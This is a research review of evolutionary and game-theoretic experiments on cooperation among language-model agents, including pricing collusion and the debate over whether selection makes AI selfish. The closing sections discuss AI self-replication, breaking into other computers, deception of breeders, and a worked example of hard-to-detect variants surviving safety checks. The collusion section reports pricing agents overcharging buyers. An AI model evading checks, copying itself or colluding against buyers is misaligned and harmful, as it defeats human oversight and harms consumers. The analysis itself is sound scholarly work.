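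A model's name can serve as a label. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) mixed 9 to 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families. In one game the agents had to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes, and in another they voted to remove members until few enough remained. The group succeeded or failed together, so no agent could gain by favouring its own family.

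When agents could see each other's model family, they agreed more with members of their own family and split into factions. This happened in all 24 experiments with family labels and in none of the 12 without them. Agents grouped by label even when the labels were false, and colours had the same effect as model names. With labels visible, success across the cooperative tasks fell from 96% to 81%, and elections took about 40% more rounds. The removal game may itself encourage factions, because it ends when the number of survivors equals the size of the smallest family.

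Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the family from the agents. Their agents still knew who had sent each message, so hiding the family doesn't have to stop agents from forming individual reputations. However, these games test coordination and give agents no incentive to free ride.

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a public goods game to test whether models contribute differently when told they are playing against themselves. In each of 20 rounds, two models received 10 points each and could put any number of them into a pot that was multiplied by 1.6. The researchers told each model that it was playing either "another AI agent" or itself. It never actually played itself, because GPT-4o was always paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. The table shows how much being told it was playing itself changed a model's average contribution per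 round.

| Model | Both told to favour the group: first prompts | Both told to favour the group: reworded | Both told to be selfish: first prompts | Both told to be selfish: reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

With the first prompts, selfish models gave more when they believed they were playing against themselves, and group-minded models gave less. The published discussion describes the selfish pairs as giving less too, which contradicts these figures. In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name every round and no longer asked for reasons, and most of the effect disappeared. So there is little evidence that models have a stable preference for copies of themselves. Even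 with such a preference, a rule of cooperating only with copies would fail if agents believed whatever name they read.

Competition between teams can raise cooperation as well. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had six copies of a model play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in three versions, five times each:

- Everyone plays everyone, and each agent tries to get the highest personal score.
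- Two teams of three compete, and agents play only against the other team.
- Two teams compete, but agents play teammates as well as rivals.

Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 cooperated most in the version with both teammates and rivals, including in first rounds, when the program hid the opponent's identity. The third model, Cogito 14B, didn't fit the pattern.

The instructions may account for much of this. In the combined version, agents had to raise their team's score as well as their own. Under the payoffs in the prompt, two teammates earn 6 points together if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating with a teammate always helps the team. Two of every agent's five opponents are teammates, and even an unknown opponent has a good chance of being one. The overall cooperation rate can therefore rise through cooperation with teammates alone.

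### Four moralities in one society

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) let such boundaries affect who survived. They placed agents in a simulated society of hunter-gatherers. Each run began with eight agents running on GPT-5 mini, two of each moral type:

- Universal agents care about everyone, whatever the others' morality.
- Reciprocal agents care about those who show similar concern for others.
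- Kin-focused agents care only about relatives, and may rob or kill anyone else to help them.
- Selfish agents want to live long and have many children, but don't look after them.

Agents lose health points over time and regain them by gathering plants or hunting. They die when their health reaches zero or when they reach a maximum age. An agent that is old and healthy enough can reproduce on its own by giving up some of its health. The child inherits its parent's moral type without mutation and starts with so little health that it usually needs feeding. The researchers don't score or select agents, so a type lasts only if its members survive and have children that survive.

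Agents can also send messages, give health to others, fight and rob. Hunting creates a social dilemma. Several agents can wear an animal down, and each failed attack injures the attacker, but the agent that kills it gets the whole reward. The others gain only if that agent shares, so agents benefit from knowing whom to hunt with.

In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents saw each other's moral types, and they had two rounds for messages and gifts before each action. The other settings made food scarce, cut the two rounds to one, or hid the moral types. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

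| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round for messages | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the baseline, kin-focused agents, which cooperated most narrowly, lasted most often. According to Zhou and colleagues, they accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own children until the family could support itself. Reruns of the baseline with Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 gave the same result, and kin-focused agents were the dominant type in 18 of the 24 runs across the three models.

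When food was scarce, agents avoided partners who shared little, and reciprocal agents did well by sharing among themselves. Some selfish agents killed each other as competitors, and kin-focused agents attacked selfish ones. When agents had only one round to exchange messages, kin-focused agents often stayed out of joint hunts because they were waiting for a clear offer to cooperate.

The decline of the kin-focused type is the best-supported result. This type survived in six of the eight baseline runs but in none of the eight runs with scarce food or fewer messages. If the settings made no difference, there would be a 1 in 286 chance that all six runs where it survived were baseline runs.

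Zhou and colleagues put more emphasis on the drawbacks of judging others. When agents couldn't see moral types, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents and refused to work with them. Universal agents helped everyone, so they didn't need to judge anybody and soon had a good reputation. They survived in all four runs with hidden moral types, compared with four of eight baseline runs.

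The explanation is plausible, but four runs are too few to establish it. If hiding the types had no effect on universal agents, there would still be a 14% chance that they survived in all four. *Why Are We Moral?* also says in its discussion that universal agents lead when messages are limited, but its published counts put reciprocal agents ahead, three runs to two. And reciprocal agents should do best where judging is easy, but they survived in only two of the eight baseline runs, where types were visible and agents had more time to talk.

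Selfish agents survived in 4 of the 20 runs, fewer than any other type, which fits the claim that selection disfavours selfishness. But in the baseline, they survived as often as reciprocal agents. Chance also matters a lot when each type starts with only two members.

### Who is in the population

All the agents in such a run used the same base model, as they did in each population of the donor game. Later experiments mixed models, but only a few at a time: three in Willis and colleagues' simulation, five in Huynh and colleagues' and six in *CoopEval*.

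None of the main evolutionary experiments includes humans in the population. Willis and colleagues simulated their 512 users. Huynh and colleagues compared their models with human groups that had played separately in an earlier experiment.

In a population without people, agents that help everyone, including people, behave identically to agents that help only other agents. Both types earn the same, so selection can't favour either one. Concern for people could disappear by chance without changing the measured rate of cooperation.

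*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) describes an experiment in which people appear only in what the agents are told. In one condition, the researchers split 64 agents into two groups. In the other, all 64 agents belong to one group and are told that everyone in the other group is human. Each agent then divides rewards between two recipients. This can test whether agents treat people differently, but the people in the other group can't return a favour, retaliate or choose other partners.

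People who joined an established population of agents might also start at a disadvantage. With 11 of the 15 OpenAI models in Chen's experiment, established group members received about 9 of 10 points and newcomers about 1. Those newcomers were other agents, so the result is only weak evidence of how people would fare.

Baker gives another reason to vary the population. There is no guarantee of how agents trained only with cooperators will respond to an uncooperative person, so he also tested his agents against fixed programs that always cooperated or always defected. These tests show whether an agent can be exploited, but the programs are a poor substitute for people, who adapt.

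### Cooperation at the buyers' expense

Sellers who keep prices high together are cooperating with each other. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $4 to make. A hundred buyers each want one, will pay up to $10, and choose the cheaper seller. If both charge the same price, each gets half the buyers. If each seller can charge either $10 or $8, they make these profits:

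| | Rival charges $10 | Rival charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges $10 | $300 | $0 |
| Seller charges $8 | $400 | $200 |

Two sellers could face a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $10 counts as cooperation. If both cooperate, each earns $100 more than if both defect, and the buyers together pay $200 more. Welfare efficiency would then be 1, its maximum, because it includes only the players' payoffs.

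Economists call it collusion when sellers hold prices above the competitive level in this way. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses autonomous collusion, in which algorithms reach such prices without being designed to collude. Earlier work found this with Q-learning agents, but competitors could exploit those agents, and they often needed long training, whereas language models can start from written instructions.

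In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language model agents that set prices in markets with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude. Seemingly harmless phrases in the prompt changed how far prices rose. Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war. A similar threat of retaliation sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

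Agents can also avoid competing by dividing the market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports this in a game where firms sell several products and choose how much of each to supply. The paper describes the result as cooperative behaviour. Institutions that support cooperation could also make collusion easier. For example, if the players in *CoopEval* were sellers, a contract that penalized defection would be a price-fixing agreement.

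The pricing experiments involve no selection, but the example can show what selection might do. Let some sellers charge $10 until their rival undercuts them and $8 from then on, while the rest always charge $8. Sellers meet in random pairs for 20 rounds. Two colluders earn $6,000 each. A colluder who meets an undercutter earns $3,800 and the undercutter $4,200, while two undercutters earn $4,000 each. If a share x of the sellers are colluders, their average lead is

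2,000x − 200

so colluders earn more once they exceed 10% of the sellers. If firms copied whichever pricing agents had earned the most, collusion would then spread, by the same reciprocity that protects cooperation elsewhere. Counting the buyers would change the result, because every dollar that the colluders gain in this market comes from them.

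## Does selection produce the cooperation, or does the model bring it along?

In the pricing example, colluders would spread because firms copied the agents that had earned the most. A population of language model agents can also become more cooperative when cooperators earn no more than the others. When a model writes a strategy for each new agent, it may make it slightly more generous than the ones it has just read, and these small increases add up over generations. An equation from evolutionary biology separates this effect from selection, and a control population without selection can show how large it is.

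### The Price equation

George Price worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he turned to evolutionary theory and published the equation that bears his name in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it as

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is each parent's trait value, such as the share of its units that an agent donates. The parent's relative fitness w is its number of descendants divided by the population's average. Δz is its descendants' average trait value minus its own, and E is the average over all parents. The covariance, Cov, is positive if parents with a high z tend to have more descendants and negative if they tend to have fewer.

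The first term measures selection, and the second measures transmission, which covers every systematic difference between parents and their descendants. The earlier calculation for random groups of 4 and 64 used only the first term and split it into selection between groups and selection within them.

*Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the Price equation applies to learning and culture as well as to genes. The equation predicts nothing by itself because it follows from the definitions of its terms, so an experimenter still has to measure both of them. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team. He replies that it is useful because it defines selection in general terms and separates selection from other causes of change.

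### A rise without selection

Suppose a program replaces six of twelve agents after each generation with newcomers that learn from the survivors. The survivors are no more generous than the average agent, but newcomers donate 5 percentage points more than the agents they learned from. Because newcomers make up half of the next population, the mean donation rises by 2.5 points. Over ten generations, which have nine transitions, it rises by 22.5 points without any selection for generosity.

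If all agents in the donor game gave the same share, raising it from 50% to 72.5% would increase their average final resources from 394 units to about 2,800, close to the range that Claude's populations reached.

We can apply the Price equation here by counting each survivor among its own descendants, as *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* does. Each survivor then has two descendants (itself and one newcomer) and each removed agent has none, so w is 2 or 0. The covariance is zero because survivors are as generous as the average agent. A survivor's descendants exceed it by 0 and 5 points, or 2.5 on average, so the transmission term is ½ × 2 × 2.5 = 2.5.

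Very different processes can produce the same rise.

| Survivors compared with removed agents | Newcomers compared with survivors | Selection term | Transmission term | Change in mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally generous | 5 points more generous | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 5 points more generous | Equally generous | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 5 points less generous | 10 points more generous | −2.5 | +5 | +2.5 |

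Average donations would follow the same curve in all three cases, even though the stingier agents survive in the last one. Mutation bias is a tendency of the copying step itself to push a trait in one direction.

Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, works out where the two forces balance. In the simplest case, selection works against a type while copying errors keep producing it. If errors turn a fraction μ of the other type into this one in each generation, and its members leave a fraction s fewer descendants, its share settles at

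μ / s

Suppose a model rewrites 2% of defectors' strategies into cooperative ones and never does the reverse, while cooperators leave 10% fewer descendants than defectors. Cooperators then hold steady at 20% of the population. If the model converts more than 10% of defectors' strategies, cooperators take over even though selection still favours defectors. The one-half limit that Foster and colleagues proved can't prevent us from wrongly crediting selection for this cooperation, because it assumes that mutation favours neither option.

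### What the donor game leaves open

Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the rewriting of strategies may favour generosity in Claude's case and stinginess in GPT-4o's. They note that Claude's newcomers were generous, while GPT-4o's gave less than the survivors of the previous generation. Part of the contrast between the two models could therefore come from how each one rewrites strategies, regardless of the norms its populations developed.

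A small bias could explain the 4.35% rise per generation in Claude's best run. If the figure is growth relative to the previous generation, the rise is a little over 2 percentage points at a starting level of about 50%, and newcomers would have to give only 4 or 5 points more than their teachers to produce it. If the figure is in percentage points, they would have to give almost 9 points more.

Comparing the donations of newcomers and survivors can't show whether selection or the model produces the cooperation, because an agent's donations depend on its partners as well as its strategy. If the population became more generous, a newcomer that copied a strategy word for word would still donate more if it matched its partners' donations, and the survivors would donate more too. The transmission term includes both increases, along with any mutation bias. Vallinder and Hughes therefore say that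 a rigorous test would compare the strategies of new agents against a fixed background population, which they leave to future work.

Some selection may be hidden in the transmission term too. A newcomer that sees its advisers' scores and mostly follows the highest scorer is using payoff-biased imitation, but an analysis that assigns one newcomer to each survivor would not count this as selection. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* describes a further complication in human culture, where people who copy a trait also alter it in non-random ways that reflect their own perceptions.

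Chance also affects the selection term. If donations have a standard deviation of 10 points across twelve agents and the program picks six survivors at random, the survivors' average will typically differ from the population's by about 3 points, more than the 2.5 points per generation in the example. A positive covariance in a single generation, or even a single run, is therefore weak evidence of selection.

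Experiments that never rewrite strategies avoid much of this ambiguity. *CoopEval* only reweighted recorded games, so its transmission term was zero and all of the change in the mix of models came from selection. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, mutation replaced a user's model or attitude with a randomly chosen alternative, which favours neither attitude. The reward networks in Cleanup and Harvest mutated by equal steps up or down. In all three cases, the researchers can say what the copying step does, but they would have to measure it if a language model did the copying.

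### A market with a control group

Pilgrim and colleagues added such a measurement to their evolutionary experiment, and they say this control addresses the gap in Vallinder and Hughes's design. In each of 25 rounds, twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents differ only in their prompts and never interact, so the experiment isn't a social dilemma.

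Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers created two markets:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer brings a fine of 500 units, so an agent has to be right 80% of the time to break even.
- In the token market, wrong answers bring no fine, but the agent pays 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. It loses money if it writes more than 100 tokens per problem.

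An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt, and the program replaces it with a new agent. Claude writes the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Claude is instructed to vary the text, but the instruction doesn't mention accuracy or cost.

In the neutral condition, the program ignores money. Each round, it removes two agents at random and has Claude rewrite the prompts of randomly chosen parents. This keeps variation and inheritance but takes away selection. The table shows averages over ten runs per condition.

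| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per problem, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points without selection. The rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs (p = 0.039, or 0.117 after correction for the number of tests), but that doesn't show that mutation is unbiased, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out some bias. Claude may add advice about careful working to a prompt for an arithmetic service simply because such prompts often contain it.

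Accuracy rose by 57 points between the first and last rounds of the accuracy market, but the gain attributable to selection was 27 points, measured against the neutral control populations. In the token market, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the control, so selection had a larger effect than the fall alone suggests. Both differences from the control were significant. The greater token use in the accuracy market was not significant, so mutation bias or chance could explain it.

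The control's neutral prompts went through more than twice as many rewritings as the prompts in the accuracy market, where bankruptcies led to only 0.74 replacements per round. The control therefore probably exaggerates how much bias contributed to the 94%. The token market is a fairer comparison because it had 1.99 replacements per round.

Family trees provide further evidence of selection. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the agents in the final population descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the neutral runs.

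### Traits that move together

Accuracy fell sharply in the token market, which never penalized wrong answers. Claude solves long multiplications more reliably when it writes out the steps. Prompts that suppressed the steps, including a surviving one that began "You are a silent calculator", saved money but made its answers less accurate.

Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. It was nearly as high in the neutral condition (0.78), so it comes from the model, not the market. Biologists call such traits, which change together because of a shared cause, correlated traits.

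The same thing could happen to generosity. If a model's more detailed strategies also tend to be more generous, and detailed strategies earn more because they punish free riders better, selection will make the population more generous even when giving more brings no advantage. The Price equation can't detect this, because a covariance measures how two things vary together, not why. An experimenter could find out by changing only the donation level in a strategy's text.

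### Cooperation before any selection

Some models cooperate by default, before any selection. In the collective risk game, most models contributed even at zero risk. Huynh and colleagues also had one model play with five scripted players. If the scripted players always give nothing, the group can't reach the target, and if they always give 4 units, the group reaches it without the model's help. The best reply in both cases is to keep everything, but no model did. Across 1,000 games with four kinds of scripted partner, the models played optimally 186 times, always in games where giving the fair share was the best reply.

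Some of these contributions may have been attempts to find out how the others would behave, but that can't explain giving after the outcome was certain. With partners who always gave 4 units, Grok contributed another 16 units on average after that point, and Qwen another 8. Huynh and colleagues hypothesize that training after the initial learning from text encourages models to contribute their share. They also point out that the prompt didn't display the running total, so some of the excess giving may come from arithmetic mistakes.

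*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares the behaviour of fixed models with the predictions of an evolutionary calculation. Five models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a copy of itself. The outcomes were penalties, which the researchers multiplied by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling leaves the incentives unchanged, as converting dollars into cents would.

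Under Fermi imitation, however, the factor affects evolution because larger payoff gaps make copying more selective. With β = 0.1, an agent has a 60% chance of copying one that scored 4 points higher. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 raises that chance to 98%. In Han and colleagues' calculation, four classic strategies coexist when stakes are tiny, and unconditional defection takes over almost completely when they are large. Defection was more common at the largest stakes than at the smallest in all 80 combinations of settings they tried.

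Taken together, the language models moved the other way, cooperating more as the stakes grew. At factors of 0.25 and above, 26% to 31% of the agents' records most resembled unconditional defection, compared with 45% to 100% in the calculation. GPT and Grok accounted for most of this trend. Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at larger ones, and its cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%.

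Han and colleagues warn that this contrast is only descriptive. The calculation follows selection among strategies, whereas the models were fixed and none replaced another. The gap therefore shows that a cooperation rate can rise for reasons unrelated to incentives, not that the models would keep cooperating if selection favored defection. Possible reasons include unfamiliar small decimals, parts of the prompt that stay the same when the payoffs change, each company's training methods, and a distorted version, learned from text, of how people react to stakes.

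An evolutionary experiment could start from a different level of cooperation merely because its designer chose different units. The choice of units can even change the effect of an instruction. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative.

### Games that models have read about

Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about these games. The prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat appear in textbooks, news articles and program libraries, so a model can write a version of tit-for-tat in the first generation, before any selection. Selection then acts on strategies that people had already found and tested.

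Such knowledge can increase or reduce cooperation. Textbooks recommend defection in a single prisoner's dilemma and often praise reciprocity in a repeated one. Vallinder and Hughes note that the differences between models could partly reflect how much each model's training data contains about a particular game. A rerun with newer models would have another problem, because their training data may include the original paper and its most successful strategies.

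Hiding the name of the game helps only partly. *CoopEval* used coded actions, and Willis and colleagues tried disguised scenarios, but a model may still recognize the game from its payoffs. Han and colleagues kept the traditional story of a criminal interrogation, which makes the game easy to recognize. A stronger test would use a new game in which the textbook strategy does badly and check whether agents abandon it.

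Whether this knowledge counts as contamination depends on the question the experiment is meant to answer. It makes the experiments poor evidence that cooperation can arise from nothing. But if the goal is to predict how a particular model will play, the experiment should also measure the effects of what the model learned in training.

### Knowing that only the best survive

Agents in the donor game knew that the best-performing half would survive. They might give generously to build a reputation, or hold back to protect their rank. Cooperation can therefore change before any agent is removed, because agents anticipate selection.

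In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, the agents didn't know the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. Neither they nor the copy of Claude that rewrote the prompts could plan for survival, so any lasting change had to come from selection, mutation bias or chance.

Agents in a donor game need to know what a donation does, so they can't be quite so ignorant, but the experimenter can still leave out the sentence about survival. Newcomers also read that their advice comes from the best-performing half, which may affect how closely they follow it even if the program chose the advisers at random.

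### The controls that are missing

In population genetics, researchers can measure mutation and reproduction separately, which lets them use evolution without selection as a baseline. *Neutral evolution* (2011) asks for more work before researchers rely on the same baseline for human language. Language models make the job easier, because an experimenter can repeat the copying step as often as necessary. For the donor game, a convincing experiment would include these comparisons:

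- Choose the six survivors at random and shuffle the scores that newcomers see, but keep the prompts and the number of replacements the same. Any remaining trend comes from the model or from chance.
- Give newcomers a survivor's exact strategy instead of asking them to modify it. This removes mutation bias and leaves selection in place.
- Have the model rewrite the same advice hundreds of times, then test the original and the new versions against the same fixed opponents. This measures the bias directly.
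- Reverse the selection by keeping the six poorest agents. If selection matters, these populations should develop differently from those that keep the richest.
- Run versions with and without the announcement that the best half will survive, each with both real and random selection. This separates the effect of knowing about selection from the effect of selection itself.

Each run should count as one data point, as it did for Pilgrim and colleagues, because agents within a run share ancestors and influence each other. Five runs per condition would be too few. If three of five Claude populations became cooperative with selection and none of five did without it, the probability of all three falling in the selection group by chance would be 1 in 12. With six of ten against none of ten, the corresponding probability would be 1 in 185. Ten neutral runs with Claude would have cost about $102.

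## What can these simulations tell us about AI systems in use?

Better controls would show what caused cooperation within a simulation, but not whether the result applies to deployed AI systems. How closely a simulation has to resemble deployment depends on its purpose. Researchers use simulations to show that something can happen, refute a claim about all models, compare models under fixed conditions, and forecast what deployed systems will do.

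### Possibilities and universal claims

Pilgrim and colleagues present their arithmetic markets as proof that AI agents can evolve under one set of conditions. They chose a task that left room for accuracy to rise or fall, and adjusted some settings in a pilot, including the mutation prompt and the number of rounds. The experiment still proves that prompts can evolve, since one clear case is enough for that. But it can't show how common such evolution is elsewhere, because the researchers picked conditions in which they could see it.

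One case can also refute a universal claim. After listing the limits of their donor game, Vallinder and Hughes conclude that it falsifies the claim that language models are "universally capable of evolving human-like cooperative behavior". Their conclusion depends on what "capable" means. GPT-4o's cooperation declined in all five runs, which refutes the claim that every model will develop cooperation under these rules and prompts, but not the claim that every model could do so under some other prompt.

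### Comparisons under fixed conditions

Willis and colleagues propose two tests that developers could run before releasing a model. Because each of their agents follows a fixed program, the researchers could check its response to every possible history of a short game. In a four-player game, zero to three of the other players cooperate in each round, so there are four possibilities per round. Over seven rounds, a program may have to move after any of 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 histories.

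The other test fills a group with collective and selfish strategies from one model and varies the mix. In the collective risk game, groups achieved high welfare with about 40% collective strategies from Claude, 45% from GPT or 50% from Gemini. But in the public goods game, Gemini did best because even its selfish strategies often contributed. The test ranks models for one game at a time and doesn't give a general score for cooperativeness.

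It also covers only the settings the researchers used. Willis and colleagues ran the models with low reasoning effort to save money, and more reasoning might have produced different strategies. Checking every history becomes impractical as games get longer. A 20-round game with four players has about 367 billion histories, and an agent that reads and writes free text can face far more situations than that.

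### Why a forecast needs more

Willis and colleagues describe their evolutionary analysis as "structural rather than predictive". It identifies the mixes of models and attitudes that selection pushes a population towards, but not how long a real population would take to reach them.

How quickly a more successful assistant spreads depends on how often users reconsider their choice. Suppose one type of assistant earns more than another by a tenth of the possible payoff range. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1 and no mutation, its share of users takes about 44 generations to grow from 50% to 90%. That is ten months if users compare their assistants every week, but 22 years if they do so only twice a year, and by then probably nobody will be using either assistant. The published results come from the end of 2,000 generations, which would take 38 years at one generation per week.

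A forecast would also need to match the other conditions of deployment. The table compares them with a typical simulation.

| | Typical simulation | AI systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects | A rule that researchers wrote | Users, companies and developers |
| What passes on | Written strategies, prompts, or a choice of model and attitude | All of these, plus weights that developers retrain |
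| Payoffs | Exact scores | Prices, reviews and rough impressions |
| Generations | Everyone moves on at the same time | No common schedule |
| Population | One to six base models, no people | Many models and versions, and people |
| Talk and tools | Often neither | Often both |
| Removal | Automatic, for low scores | Owners can switch an agent off for any reason |

### Who selects, and what they can see

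Vallinder and Hughes interpret the end of a generation in two ways. Users may switch agents when they see theirs doing worse than others, or providers may change the prompt or base model of agents that underperform. These could affect cooperation differently, because a user gains when their own agent earns more, even at other people's expense, while a provider whose agents fill a whole group has reason to care about the group's total earnings. The Cleanup and Harvest simulations also selected shared reward networks by the group's total. The donor game selects agents by individual score, so it is closer to users switching agents than to a provider improving a whole group.

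The simulations also leave out some reasons for users' choices, such as brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which Willis and colleagues mention. Their simulated users tell each other which model and attitude they use and roughly how satisfied they are, but the program compares exact payoffs. Real users' impressions are noisier, which weakens selection. In the small public goods groups, the number of users who stayed collective depended heavily on the strength of selection, so a forecast would need a good estimate of how strongly payoffs influence real users.

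None of the evolutionary experiments with language models changed a model's weights, so these experiments can show which models people might choose and which prompts might spread, but not how the models would change if developers trained each new version on the record of the previous version.

The anonymous game in large groups may most closely resemble deployment. Willis and colleagues give the example of an online service shared by many assistants, which slows down for everyone when too many use it heavily. The assistants can't identify each other or negotiate. The researchers also cite a real case in which programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went down. But the owner of a service can often identify heavy users by their accounts and limit them, which nobody can do in the simulated game.

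An owner can also switch off a profitable agent because it harmed someone, whereas agents in the simulations disappear only when they score badly or by chance. Switching off harmful agents would select against exploitation directly if the owner notices the harm and cares about it. The owner may not do so when agents overuse a shared resource, because most of the harm falls on other people.

### Will selection make AI systems selfish?

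These differences are central to a dispute about whether evolution makes advanced AI dangerous. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favour selfish AI systems. He starts from Lewontin's conditions, which he expects AI systems to meet. He argues that natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and that the exceptions depend on circumstances such as kinship or returned favours. He doesn't expect these circumstances to restrain AI systems that surpass humans in every kind of thinking.

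*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, calls a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans, whether or not the selfishness is deliberate. For example, an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand counts as selfish, because it reduces human control.

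In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and a dog that attacks people often dies before it can reproduce. Such breeding counts as natural selection under Lewontin's definition, yet it favours the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks relies on this broad definition to show that AI systems evolve, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses the traits.

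For Boudry and Friederich, the crucial question is who controls reproduction. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, so the systems are domesticated. GPT-4 didn't create GPT-5 by copying itself with small variations and competing against other models. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, because an army could select the most lethal ones. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money.

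In the Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in living things. He considers it a stronger reason for concern than the more common argument that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power because power helps with almost every goal.

### How close is the feral case?

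In 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned that AI systems capable of evolving may soon emerge. According to the abstract reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral. He classes developers' methods for improving prompts and models as breeder scenarios, because people define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage.

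Boudry then published a shorter version of his criticism in the same journal, arguing that the trio had overstated how near the danger is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that breeding can go wrong too. A breeder judges a complex AI system by its behaviour in tests, and tests can miss rare failures. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, a thousand test runs have a 90% chance of missing the failure.

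They also point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so, though they acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Copying alone isn't evolution, and Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses spread without changing. To evolve, a population of escaped agents would also need differences that pass from one copy to the next. The prompts in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets show one way this could happen, if escaped agents rewrote their own instructions as they spread.

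Deception is another point of disagreement. Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. In a Darwinian explanation, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it.

Imperfect control could favour AI systems that are hard to detect, even if none of them initially plans to deceive. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports this argument from Müller and colleagues' original paper, along with the comparison to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Suppose that a safety check removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of the hard-to-detect ones. If the hard-to-detect type starts at 1% of the population, it makes up a third of the survivors after one check and 96%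 after two. The argument assumes that the survivors reproduce and pass on the trait, which Boudry and Friederich think developers can prevent.

The two sides are closer on what to do. Boudry and Friederich write that humans must always control the reproduction of AI systems. Müller and his coauthors want this control to be central and complete, according to a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The two sides disagree more about timing. Müller and his coauthors argue that the stakes justify regulation before the evidence is certain.

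Pilgrim and colleagues also list Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao among those who warn of uncontrolled evolution. Ramsey and Tao titled their 2026 article *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, so not everyone who sees a risk traces it to selfishness, the trait Hendrycks emphasizes.

### Which premises the simulations test

Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment supports the premise that selection can act on language model agents. But the researchers built a market that met Lewontin's conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that selection already acts on such agents outside the laboratory.

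The simulations give mixed support to the premise that selection favours selfishness. Selection usually worked against aggressive strategies in long two-player games without errors, but it favoured selfish attitudes in anonymous groups of 64. Hendrycks is right that cooperation needs special circumstances, but those circumstances were easy to create among agents that meet repeatedly. The games also measure how agents treat each other, whereas Hendrycks is concerned with how they treat humans. Agents that cooperate to overcharge buyers would count as cooperative in the games but selfish in his sense.

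No simulation discussed here tests the feral case, because researchers wrote the rules for survival and copying, and no agent could copy itself onto another computer or avoid removal. The language model experiments are all breeder scenarios, so they can show whether breeders get what they want.

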